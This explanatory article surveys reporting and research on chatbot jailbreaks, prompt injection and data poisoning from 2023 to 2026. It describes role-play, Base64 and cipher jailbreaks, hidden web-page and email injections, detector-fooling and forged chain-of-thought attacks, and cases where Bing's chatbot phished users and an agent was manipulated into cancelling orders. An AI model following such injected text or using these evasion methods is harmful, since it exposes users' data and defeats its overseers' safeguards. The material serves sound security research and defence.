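# MIT Technology Review's reporting on chatbot security, jailbreaks and prompt injection

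## The April 2023 article and the reporting that followed

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology owns MIT Technology Review, a magazine about new technology that dates back to 1899. In April 2023 the magazine published *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, a short article on how easily people could misuse chatbots, by Melissa Heikkilä, who covered artificial intelligence there. Heikkilä and two colleagues, Will Douglas Heaven and Grace Huckins, wrote about the subject at least nine more times by July 2026.

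Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Many of the security problems arise because a model receives both its instructions and the material they concern as text.

Until early 2023 a chatbot was mostly a text box: one person typed, and the same person read the reply. Then, in late March, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it was letting people build ChatGPT into products that browse the internet and interact with it. Startups were already using this to make assistants that could book flights or put meetings on a calendar. Microsoft had put a chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, into its Bing search engine and its Edge browser. So strangers' text now flowed into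 the model, and what came out could have effects in the world. (The usual name today for such a system is an agent: a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, with which it can act. Heikkilä wrote of "virtual assistants".)

### Three kinds of abuse

Misusing these systems took no programming skill, Heikkilä argued, and nobody knew how to stop it.

The most familiar kind of misuse was the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot that declines to tell an off-colour joke might tell it if the user asks it to play a rude pirate. Role-play like this was a standard trick in 2023. Users on Reddit and similar sites had spent the previous year trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT, and had got it to endorse racism and conspiracy theories, or to suggest shoplifting. OpenAI said that it added the jailbreaks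 it saw to the model's training data. It also used adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks to learn to resist them. Heikkilä thought that a new jailbreak turned up for every fix.

Heikkilä expected a far bigger problem from the new assistants. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. For example, a paragraph pasted into a translation app might contain a request for a silly phrase, and the app might print that phrase instead of a translation. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, tried a harmless one by adding a request to mention cows, written in white letters, to an online biography page. An AI-written biography of Narayanan then mentioned cows.

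An attacker can use the same method to do harm, without the victim making any mistake, by sending an email with hidden instructions. The recipient's assistant reads the email, treats the hidden text as a request, and sends the attacker personal information from other messages or writes to the victim's contacts on the attacker's behalf. Kai Greshake, a security researcher at Sequire Technology and a student at Saarland University, had used a hidden prompt to make Bing's chatbot produce a scam pitch. He said attackers used to have to trick people into running harmful code on their computers, but can skip that step with a language model.

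Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with a model's training data to change how it later behaves. For example, someone who adds enough mislabelled pictures to an image generator's training data might make it produce cats when users ask for dogs. Companies collect training data by scraping the web, and they were trusting that nobody had tampered with it, according to Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich. Tramèr and researchers from Google, Nvidia and the startup Robust Intelligence had shown that they could get content of their choosing into large data sets for $60. The more often something appears in the training data, the stronger the association the model learns, so an attacker with enough examples could permanently influence a model's output.

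These problems have the same cause, though Heikkilä mostly leaves the reader to work it out. Models follow instructions in the text they are given, and companies were giving them text that nobody had vetted. Poisoning fits this description a little less well, because a poisoned model has learned from bad examples rather than obeyed an instruction, but it involves the same misplaced trust in text from the open web. The attacks differ in who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the maker's rules. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, and the attacker may be someone they have never heard of. Poisoning can reach everyone who later uses the model.

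The evidence for the three was also uneven. Jailbreaks were widespread and easy to look up. Heikkilä cited two researchers who had demonstrated indirect prompt injection on their own web pages, but reported no victims. Another team had shown that poisoning was cheap, but had looked for real attacks and found no evidence of any. The "disaster" in the headline was therefore a forecast, taken from Tramèr, who said, "I think this is going to be pretty much a disaster". Tramèr also expected poisoning attacks sooner or later, because chatbots in search engines would give people a financial reason to try. The article relies rather heavily on Tramèr for both its most pessimistic quotation and its poisoning research, but the other researchers it quotes were independent of that work and no more optimistic.

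Google and OpenAI declined to comment when Heikkilä asked how they were fixing these vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it was working with its developers to monitor misuse and reduce the risks, but conceded that the problem was real. "There is no silver bullet at this point," said Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's work on AI security. He did not comment on whether the team had found any indirect prompt injection before Bing's chatbot was released. Narayanan was surprised that companies were taking what he called a "whack-a-mole approach" and thought they should do much more research in advance.

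### Why there was no fix

Heikkilä relied on Simon Willison, an independent researcher and software developer, for the claim that no good fix existed. Willison had coined the term "prompt injection" seven months earlier, and his reasons for choosing it explain what kind of fix was missing.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted on Twitter the day before. Goodside had told GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to print a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 printed it. Goodside then wrote a much longer prompt that warned the model that the text might contain tricks and told it never to fall for them. GPT-3 printed the joke phrase again.

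This mattered because developers were building products that pasted the user's text after a fixed instruction and sent both to the model as a single string. Within days, Twitter users were manipulating a live bot from a recruitment startup that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. They got the bot to repeat gibberish and recite the instructions its developer had given it.

Willison saw a parallel with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a poorly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, an attacker can type a "username" that ends the original command early and adds a new one, such as an order to delete a table. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and passing the username separately, so that the database software treats the username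 as data, whatever it contains.

Willison wanted the same arrangement for language models, with one channel for instructions and another for the material. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the instruction and the input, but the model still followed instructions placed in the input field. Goodside tried wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a format that marked it as data, but another user found a way around that. Some people suggested having a second AI check for injections, but an attacker can include instructions for the checker too. In one demonstration, the injected text included an instruction to report that nothing had happened, and the detector did. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote of knowing how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but having no idea how to beat this one reliably.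 In April 2023, the month of Heikkilä's article, Willison added a note to the original post saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

"No known fix" had a fairly exact meaning in 2023, at least for prompt injection. Developers could make an attack less likely to work, but they had no counterpart to the database placeholder that would rule the attack out whatever the attacker wrote. A model that resists 99 attempts in 100 is a real improvement, but it doesn't provide that guarantee.

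### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Heikkilä's article blurs the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection, which turned out to be important. In the part about jailbreaking, it uses "prompt injections" to mean prompts that direct the model to ignore its previous directions and safety guardrails. A few paragraphs later, it uses "indirect prompt injection" to mean hidden text on a website. A newcomer could easily conclude that indirect prompt injection is just a jailbreak delivered remotely.

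Many people used the words that way. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on the model, and it works because the application joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. Willison's test is that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". The name comes from SQL injection, which exploits the same kind of joining.

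The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters in practice. A company that builds an email assistant may not worry much about a user who coaxes an insult out of it, but it should worry about a stranger's email that gets the assistant to forward the user's mail. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not obviously prevent this, because forwarding mail is a legitimate task for an email assistant, and the problem is that the wrong person has requested it. A developer who thinks of prompt injection as a way of making chatbots say rude things will look for a better-behaved model, when the more urgent question is what the assistant can access.

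Unlike Willison, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, classes jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes this difference. OWASP's grouping has some logic, since both attacks change a model's behaviour through crafted text. Willison's test also doesn't fully separate the two. ChatGPT places OpenAI's instructions ahead of whatever the user types, so even an ordinary jailbreak there joins an untrusted string to a trusted one. It is probably easier to classify attacks by whose wishes they override. An attack is a jailbreak if a user gets past the rules that the model's maker trained into it, and an injection if an outsider's text overrides what the developer or the user asked for. The attack on the remote-work bot was therefore an injection, since strangers' tweets overrode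 the startup's instructions.

By 2026 the magazine had adopted the distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections. Heaven described jailbreaks in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (July 2026) as a user tricking a model into doing what its makers do not want, and prompt injections as a hacker slipping a model new instructions. Heaven also reported research that helps explain why people conflate the two. Chatbots now label each stretch of a model's input with a role, which marks it as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Many attacks of both kinds get the model to treat text from one role as if it had come from another.

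### The later articles

Within six months, Heikkilä again called language models "a security and privacy disaster", in *Why Big Tech's bet on AI assistants is so risky* (October 2023). By then, companies were giving assistants access to people's emails, calendars and private messages. *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, published the same month, portrayed data poisoning sympathetically. It introduced Nightshade, a tool that lets artists make invisible changes to their images so that a model trained on them without permission learns the wrong things.

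In *Five ways criminals are using AI* (May 2024), Heikkilä reported that criminals had mostly given up developing their own AI models and preferred reliable tricks with existing tools. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro described most of them as regular people who want to get their work done faster.

Heaven wrote next about the defenders. *How OpenAI stress-tests its large language models* (November 2024) dealt with red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system, with people or with software, to find weaknesses before others do. *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (February 2025) covered a defence from the company that makes Claude. Huckins took up the agents. When *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* appeared in June 2025, the assistants that Heikkilä had worried about were ordinary products: OpenAI's Operator could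 order groceries through a browser, and coding tools such as Claude Code could change an entire code base on a single command. Huckins asked in February 2026 whether anyone could make such an assistant safe, in *Is a secure AI assistant possible?*

Heaven wrote both of the July 2026 articles. *Meet GPT-Red* is about a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models, so that they learn to withstand the attacks it finds. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, however, is about researchers who argue that no amount of such training will fully solve the problem.

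| Date | Author | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Heikkilä | *Why Big Tech's bet on AI assistants is so risky* | Assistants with access to private data |
| October 2023 | Heikkilä | *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* | Nightshade |
| May 2024 | Heikkilä | *Five ways criminals are using AI* | Criminal uses of existing AI tools |
| November 2024 | Heaven | *How OpenAI stress-tests its large language models* | Red-teaming at OpenAI |
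| February 2025 | Heaven | *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* | A defence against jailbreaks |
| June 2025 | Huckins | *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* | Risks of autonomous agents |
| February 2026 | Huckins | *Is a secure AI assistant possible?* | Security of personal assistants |
| July 2026 | Heaven | *Meet GPT-Red* | OpenAI's automated attacker |
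| July 2026 | Heaven | *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* | How models confuse roles |

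## Jailbreaking and training models against known attacks

Late in its training, a chatbot learns to refuse some requests. It learns this from a much smaller and narrower set of examples than the text it first learned to continue. A refusal comes from the same word-by-word prediction as any other reply, so a jailbreak works by making a refusal less likely, which makes an answer more likely.

### Why role-play worked

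Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how companies train models to refuse.

One reason jailbreaks work is that a model's objectives compete. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so an attacker can attach a harmless instruction to a harmful request. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful sentence. The model writes the sentence because it is harmless, then continues into the answer because cheerful agreement is rarely followed by a refusal in text. When the researchers replaced the cheerful sentence with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

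The role-play jailbreaks of 2023 exploited the same conflict. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), gave the model dense instructions for playing an AI without restrictions and asked it to start its replies with the character's name. Asking a model to play a character is normally legitimate, but to stay in this role the model had to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

The other weakness is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of text than the rest of a model's training. GPT-4 and Claude had learned to read Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits, but their refusal training probably included no requests written that way. So they could understand a harmful request in Base64 and answer it as if it were harmless. Attackers can exploit the same gap with ciphers, unusual output formats and sensitive words split into pieces.

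Wei and colleagues tested attacks of both kinds on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming and 317 that GPT-4 had generated. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' red-teaming, which safety training had been meant to handle. The researchers counted any on-topic reply as a success and did not grade the quality of the information. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since refusal training has to keep up with everything a model can do.

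### Whack-a-mole

The "whack-a-mole" that Narayanan criticised was the cycle of training models on known jailbreaks while users found new ones. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2023 that OpenAI was already using other chatbots to look for ways to break ChatGPT, rather than relying only on users to find them.

The research by Wei and colleagues suggests that the cycle continues because training on a jailbreak teaches a model to refuse that prompt and others like it, but the next attacker only needs one that looks different enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found that combining known attacks can be enough, even when the model resists each one separately.

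Narayanan's criticism was fair, but fixing jailbreaks as they appear still has some value. It stops people who copy an old jailbreak from Reddit, and they probably far outnumber those who can invent one. It works better if the company finds the holes first, and the magazine's later articles are largely about attempts to do that.

Heaven's *How OpenAI stress-tests its large language models* (November 2024) covered two papers from OpenAI, one about outside human testers and the other about a model that invents attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that the company recruits outsiders who know things its own staff may not, such as a scientific field, a region's politics or a language. It decides which version of the model they test and gives them instructions and an interface. Afterwards, it checks their findings against its policies, which may need changing,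 and turns some of the findings into automated tests for later models.

Software can generate far more attacks than people can, but those attacks have tended to be either varied or effective, not both. A model that learns by trial and error finds one trick that works and repeats it with small changes. A model that is simply asked for ideas produces varied attacks, but few of them work.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split automated red teaming into two steps. First, a language model generates many goals for an attacker and writes a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether a reply explains how to launder money. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model. Another model answers the yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and the attacker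 earns a reward if the attack succeeded. To discourage repetition, the reward is larger if the attack's style or tactics differ from those already tried. The researchers used the method for both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections.

An attacking model works from a list of goals, so it is unlikely to find a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. A human expert might notice that harm, but can't write thousands of variations on an attack. Human testing also gets harder as models improve, because testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

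### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's defence puts filters around the model without changing the model itself. The company was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone with little training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, and could get them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the filters. The researchers start by writing a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes large numbers of questions and answers about both permitted and forbidden topics. The researchers make more examples by translating these,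 paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests so that the filters don't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry.

They use this material to train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the classifier stops the reply. Because the rules are in plain English, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

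Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. The best attempt got five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, although nine attempts got more than six answers at half that level of detail.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part, told Heaven (February 2025) that it often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. The 3,000 hours of testing therefore showed that filters could stop universal jailbreaks in a system that refused so many requests that hardly anyone would want to use it.

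Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the prompts worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power. These figures, which people usually quote, come from a different system from the one the 183 testers attacked.

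In February 2025, Anthropic put a practical version online for a week and let people try to jailbreak it on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Some 339 people got through at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

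Ciphers were among the most successful methods. Yuekang Li, a jailbreak researcher at the University of New South Wales, had told Heaven that a smart enough model could converse in a cipher that the filter would miss. Role-play and swapping dangerous words for innocent ones also worked. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, had not promised unbreakable filters. Sharma told Heaven that the question that mattered was "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?"

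*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness in the design. The old filters judged the prompt and the reply separately, so an attacker could define a code in the prompt and get a reply that looked innocent by itself. For example, a reply about "food flavorings" would look dangerous only to a reader who knew what the words stood for. The new classifier evaluates the prompt and reply together.

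To save money, a "probe" first checks every conversation using the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. It passes only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to the more expensive classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost at about 1%, and the system refused only 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial.

In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious hole and no universal jailbreak. The old system had 13 serious holes in 695,000 attempts. If the attempts were equally good, testers would have found three or four holes in the new system at the old rate, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. So the new system is probably harder to break, but the count is small. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

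### GPT-Red

OpenAI still trains its models on attacks, but a model called GPT-Red now produces many of them. Heaven's *Meet GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that it mostly uses prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. This is the cycle Heikkilä described in 2023, on a far larger scale.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Each round takes place in a simulated setting, such as a browser or an email account, and GPT-Red controls one part of it, like a web page's banner or the body of an email. GPT-Red is rewarded if it gets a defending model to do what the attack asks. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task, so they can't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to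 find new ones. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated a 2025 red-teaming contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red hadn't trained on the contest's scenarios, but it found a working attack in 84% of them, while the human testers found one in 13%.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against Vendy, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had only a description of Vendy and a simulated copy to work from. It practised on the copy and then attacked the live agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

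The evidence for the defence is also good, though less straightforward. Heaven reported that GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. The success rate of one type, which forges entries in a model's chain of thought (the notes it writes before answering), fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10%. The defence failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, meaning those that do not arrive in a web page or other document.

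That last figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, most of which were presumably weaker than its best. A determined attacker would use the best ones, so 23% may be the more useful number. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so someone using different kinds of attacks might do better.

GPT-Red is poor at hiding instructions in images and at attacks that need a long conversation, which human attackers manage easily. OpenAI therefore still uses human testers, and sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person has found and asks it for every variation. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Heaven that self-play was a good approach and that the results looked very promising. Ji expected human expertise to remain important, and wanted to know where human testing was most needed.

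OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Sol. According to OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). GPT-5.6 had already scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, but those tests may differ from the ones used for GPT-6 Sol, so the scores don't show whether the newer model is better.

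SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a reason to combine trained refusals with filters. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests. The versions with the full set of safeguards had refused them throughout.

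### What a few percent means for a persistent attacker

Anthropic reported that its 2025 classifiers stopped 95.6% of attacks and let 4.4% through, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 4.4% per attempt, an attacker has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

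| Test result | Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreaks, Claude with the 2025 classifiers | 4.4% | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Indirect injections, GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of working, whatever happened to the others. But someone who sends the same failed prompt a hundred times will probably fail every time, so the table exaggerates the danger from a lazy attacker. It may understate the danger from a skilled attacker, who learns from each failure, as GPT-Red did when it practised on the simulated vending machine. The company can also respond. Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and fix weaknesses as it finds them.

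The attacker's goal matters too. One success may be enough to steal a password, but making a weapon takes many correct steps. In a simple model that Sharma and colleagues based on their best tester, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

The assumption of independence favours the defender here, but it fails for a universal jailbreak, because a prompt that works for one step is likely to work for the rest. The attacker's chance of getting all ten answers could then be close to the chance of getting one.

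## Hidden instructions in web pages and emails

Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot has to talk to it, but an attacker using indirect prompt injection only has to leave text where an assistant is likely to read it. Each assistant that reads the text gives the attacker another chance, so even an attack that rarely works could succeed on a busy page.

### From a web page to the reply

The two Bing experiments in MIT Technology Review's April 2023 article follow the same steps, starting with the attacker planting text on a web page. Narayanan wrote his request about cows in white text, which human visitors couldn't see but a program would read along with the rest of the page.

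Next, someone gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as writing a biography. The assistant finds relevant pages, and the software around the model copies their text into one long string with the developer's instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. The model predicts what should come next from the whole string, so a request in the middle of a web page can affect the prediction much as a request from the user would. According to the biography, Narayanan had received several awards but, unfortunately, none for work with cows. The model fitted the request into its answer so smoothly that a reader who didn't know about the hidden text might have taken the line for an odd joke.

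Greshake hid a prompt on a website and then opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing's chatbot could read whatever page was on the screen. The chatbot posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted Microsoft products and tried to get the user's credit card details. The user only had to visit the page for this to happen. The pitch was probably more convincing than a phishing email because it came from Microsoft's own chatbot in Microsoft's own browser.

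### What else an attacker could do

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and explored what an attacker could do with it. They tested attacks on Bing's chatbot and on mock assistants they built with OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. These assistants had simulated tools for searching the web, handling email, reading an address book and saving notes.

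In one test, hidden instructions told Bing's chatbot to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but left it to work out how. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about the user's plans and job, and then asked whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website. The link contained the name in scrambled form, so clicking it could have sent the name to the attacker.

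The researchers used the mock assistants to test what might happen with more tools. One read an email containing hidden instructions and forwarded it to the user's contacts. If the contacts had similar assistants, the message could keep spreading like a computer worm. Another assistant saved part of an injection in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read the notes and started following the attacker's instructions again. In a third test, the assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's simulated server, so the attacker could change the attack after planting it.

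The Bing tests also exposed a gap in Microsoft's filters. The chatbot ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed one that came from a web page. In most cases it then kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the session.

All of these demonstrations showed that an attack could work, but they didn't measure how often it would. The mock assistants handled prepared material and couldn't reach real systems. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective when the researchers placed the injection in a larger program.

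### Assistants with access to email

A chatbot with no tools can do little beyond misleading its user. The danger grows when an assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send data out, as email assistants do. This was the basis of Heikkilä's warning in *Why Big Tech's bet on AI assistants is so risky* (October 2023), which called indirect prompt injection "ridiculously easy to execute". The email attack that Greshake's team had tried on a mock assistant was becoming relevant to real products.

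Researchers have since carried out such attacks on widely used assistants. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported two in one week of August. One team got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, to leak a password from a user's inbox. Another got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to leak users' chats and other personal information. xAI had known about the problem since June, but the attack still worked when the article appeared on August 20.

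These attacks came from researchers, and what people have planted on the open web so far is much cruder. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or include useful context in a summary, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. One page was designed to trap agents in an endless stream of text.

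A few injections were meant to steal data, and some sites had commands to delete the files on a visitor's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the starting number.

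The scan would have missed injections with unusual wording. It also left out most social media and could not cover private email, where a thief looking for passwords has more reason to try. So the results are good evidence that the public web was not yet full of competent attacks in early 2026, but weak evidence about targeted attacks. Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more useful targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

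### Three defences and their costs

Huckins returned to the problem in *Is a secure AI assistant possible?* (February 2026), which discusses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and connect to their own accounts. The article describes three defences, each of which makes the assistant less useful in some way: training the model to ignore injected commands, using a second model to detect them, and restricting what the agent may do.

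Training has to teach a model to ignore commands from strangers, but people often want an assistant to act on a stranger's email, such as a request for an invoice by Friday. A model that is too suspicious would miss that request. A model can also resist an attack and still do its job badly. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect injections on 19 models, found that attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, one of the lower rates. But the model's score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one, although it almost never refused outright.

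A detector uses extra computing power and raises false alarms. In Google's scan, most of the text that matched the first search was harmless, and much of it came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. An overcautious detector might therefore block a security newsletter, while a lax one misses disguised attacks, such as the encrypted instructions used against Grok. The detector also reads the attacker's text, as Willison found in 2022, so that text may manipulate it too.

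Restrictions don't depend on the model recognising an attack. If an assistant has no means of sending email, no hidden instruction can make it send any. This is the closest thing to the database placeholder that Willison wanted, but people want an email assistant partly so that it can send email. Developers can compromise by having the user approve each message, but then the user has to read them all, and may start clicking "yes" without looking.

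It is also hard to know which abilities are safe. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that even when an assistant can only search and read, a search query or a request for a web page can carry private information to an attacker. An assistant with no way to send anything can still give its user a false summary.

### How a model tells who is speaking

Willison wanted separate channels for instructions and data, and role labels are the closest thing chatbots have. Users can't add these labels by typing them. Each role has a different level of authority: the developer's text takes priority over the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool, including web pages, as information and never as instructions. However, the labels are part of the same string as everything else, so the model has to learn in training to treat the labelled parts differently.

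In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether models do this. Heaven's late July article is based on their paper.

The researchers first needed a way to measure which role a model perceives. A model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which changes with the surrounding text. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside five labels: developer, user, chain of thought, reply and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the numbers. Since the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only what difference the label made. On new text, the probe estimated how likely it was that the model perceived each word as having each role.

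They tried this on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's chain of thought an average probability of 85% of being chain of thought. When the researchers removed all the labels, the figure was 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's text, it was 85% again, and the probe gave the chain of thought only a 2% probability of being the user's text.

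So writing style had much the same effect inside the model as the label did, and it outweighed the label when the two conflicted. This also held for text that sounds like a user but has a tool label, the combination that matters most for web pages. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, the probes gave such text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, and gave the correct role, tool, never more than 20%.

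The researchers then built an attack that imitates a model's chain of thought. It succeeded about 60% of the time against six OpenAI models that nearly always resisted standard attacks. (GPT-Red found a similar attack at around the same time.) To check that style was responsible, they had another model reword the imitation reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

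They also tested ordinary injections by asking an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets, presented in 212 ways. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like the user's text, and 70% when it scored the command as most like it. The probe measured this before the model had written anything, so the score was a real prediction. The 212 versions may have differed in other ways that affected the model, but the relationship also held among versions that attributed the command to the same role.

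Models can confuse roles even without an attacker. In a longer write-up, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. An agent that needs the user's permission before doing something important could then approve its own request.

### Whether full security is impossible

Heaven's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* opens with the researchers' argument that nobody can make language models fully secure. This is stronger than Ye's statement to Heaven that there was "a real probability" that the problem was fundamentally unsolvable. It is also stronger than the paper, which leaves open how design and training might give models a clean separation between roles. The write-up predicts endless whack-a-mole only if models never learn to perceive roles properly.

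The experiments do show that the tested models had not learned this. The researchers ran their probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Probes need access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders for their leading models, so the evidence about GPT-5 covers only its behaviour. Cui and Ye told Heaven that they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but acknowledged that the models in the paper dated from 2025.

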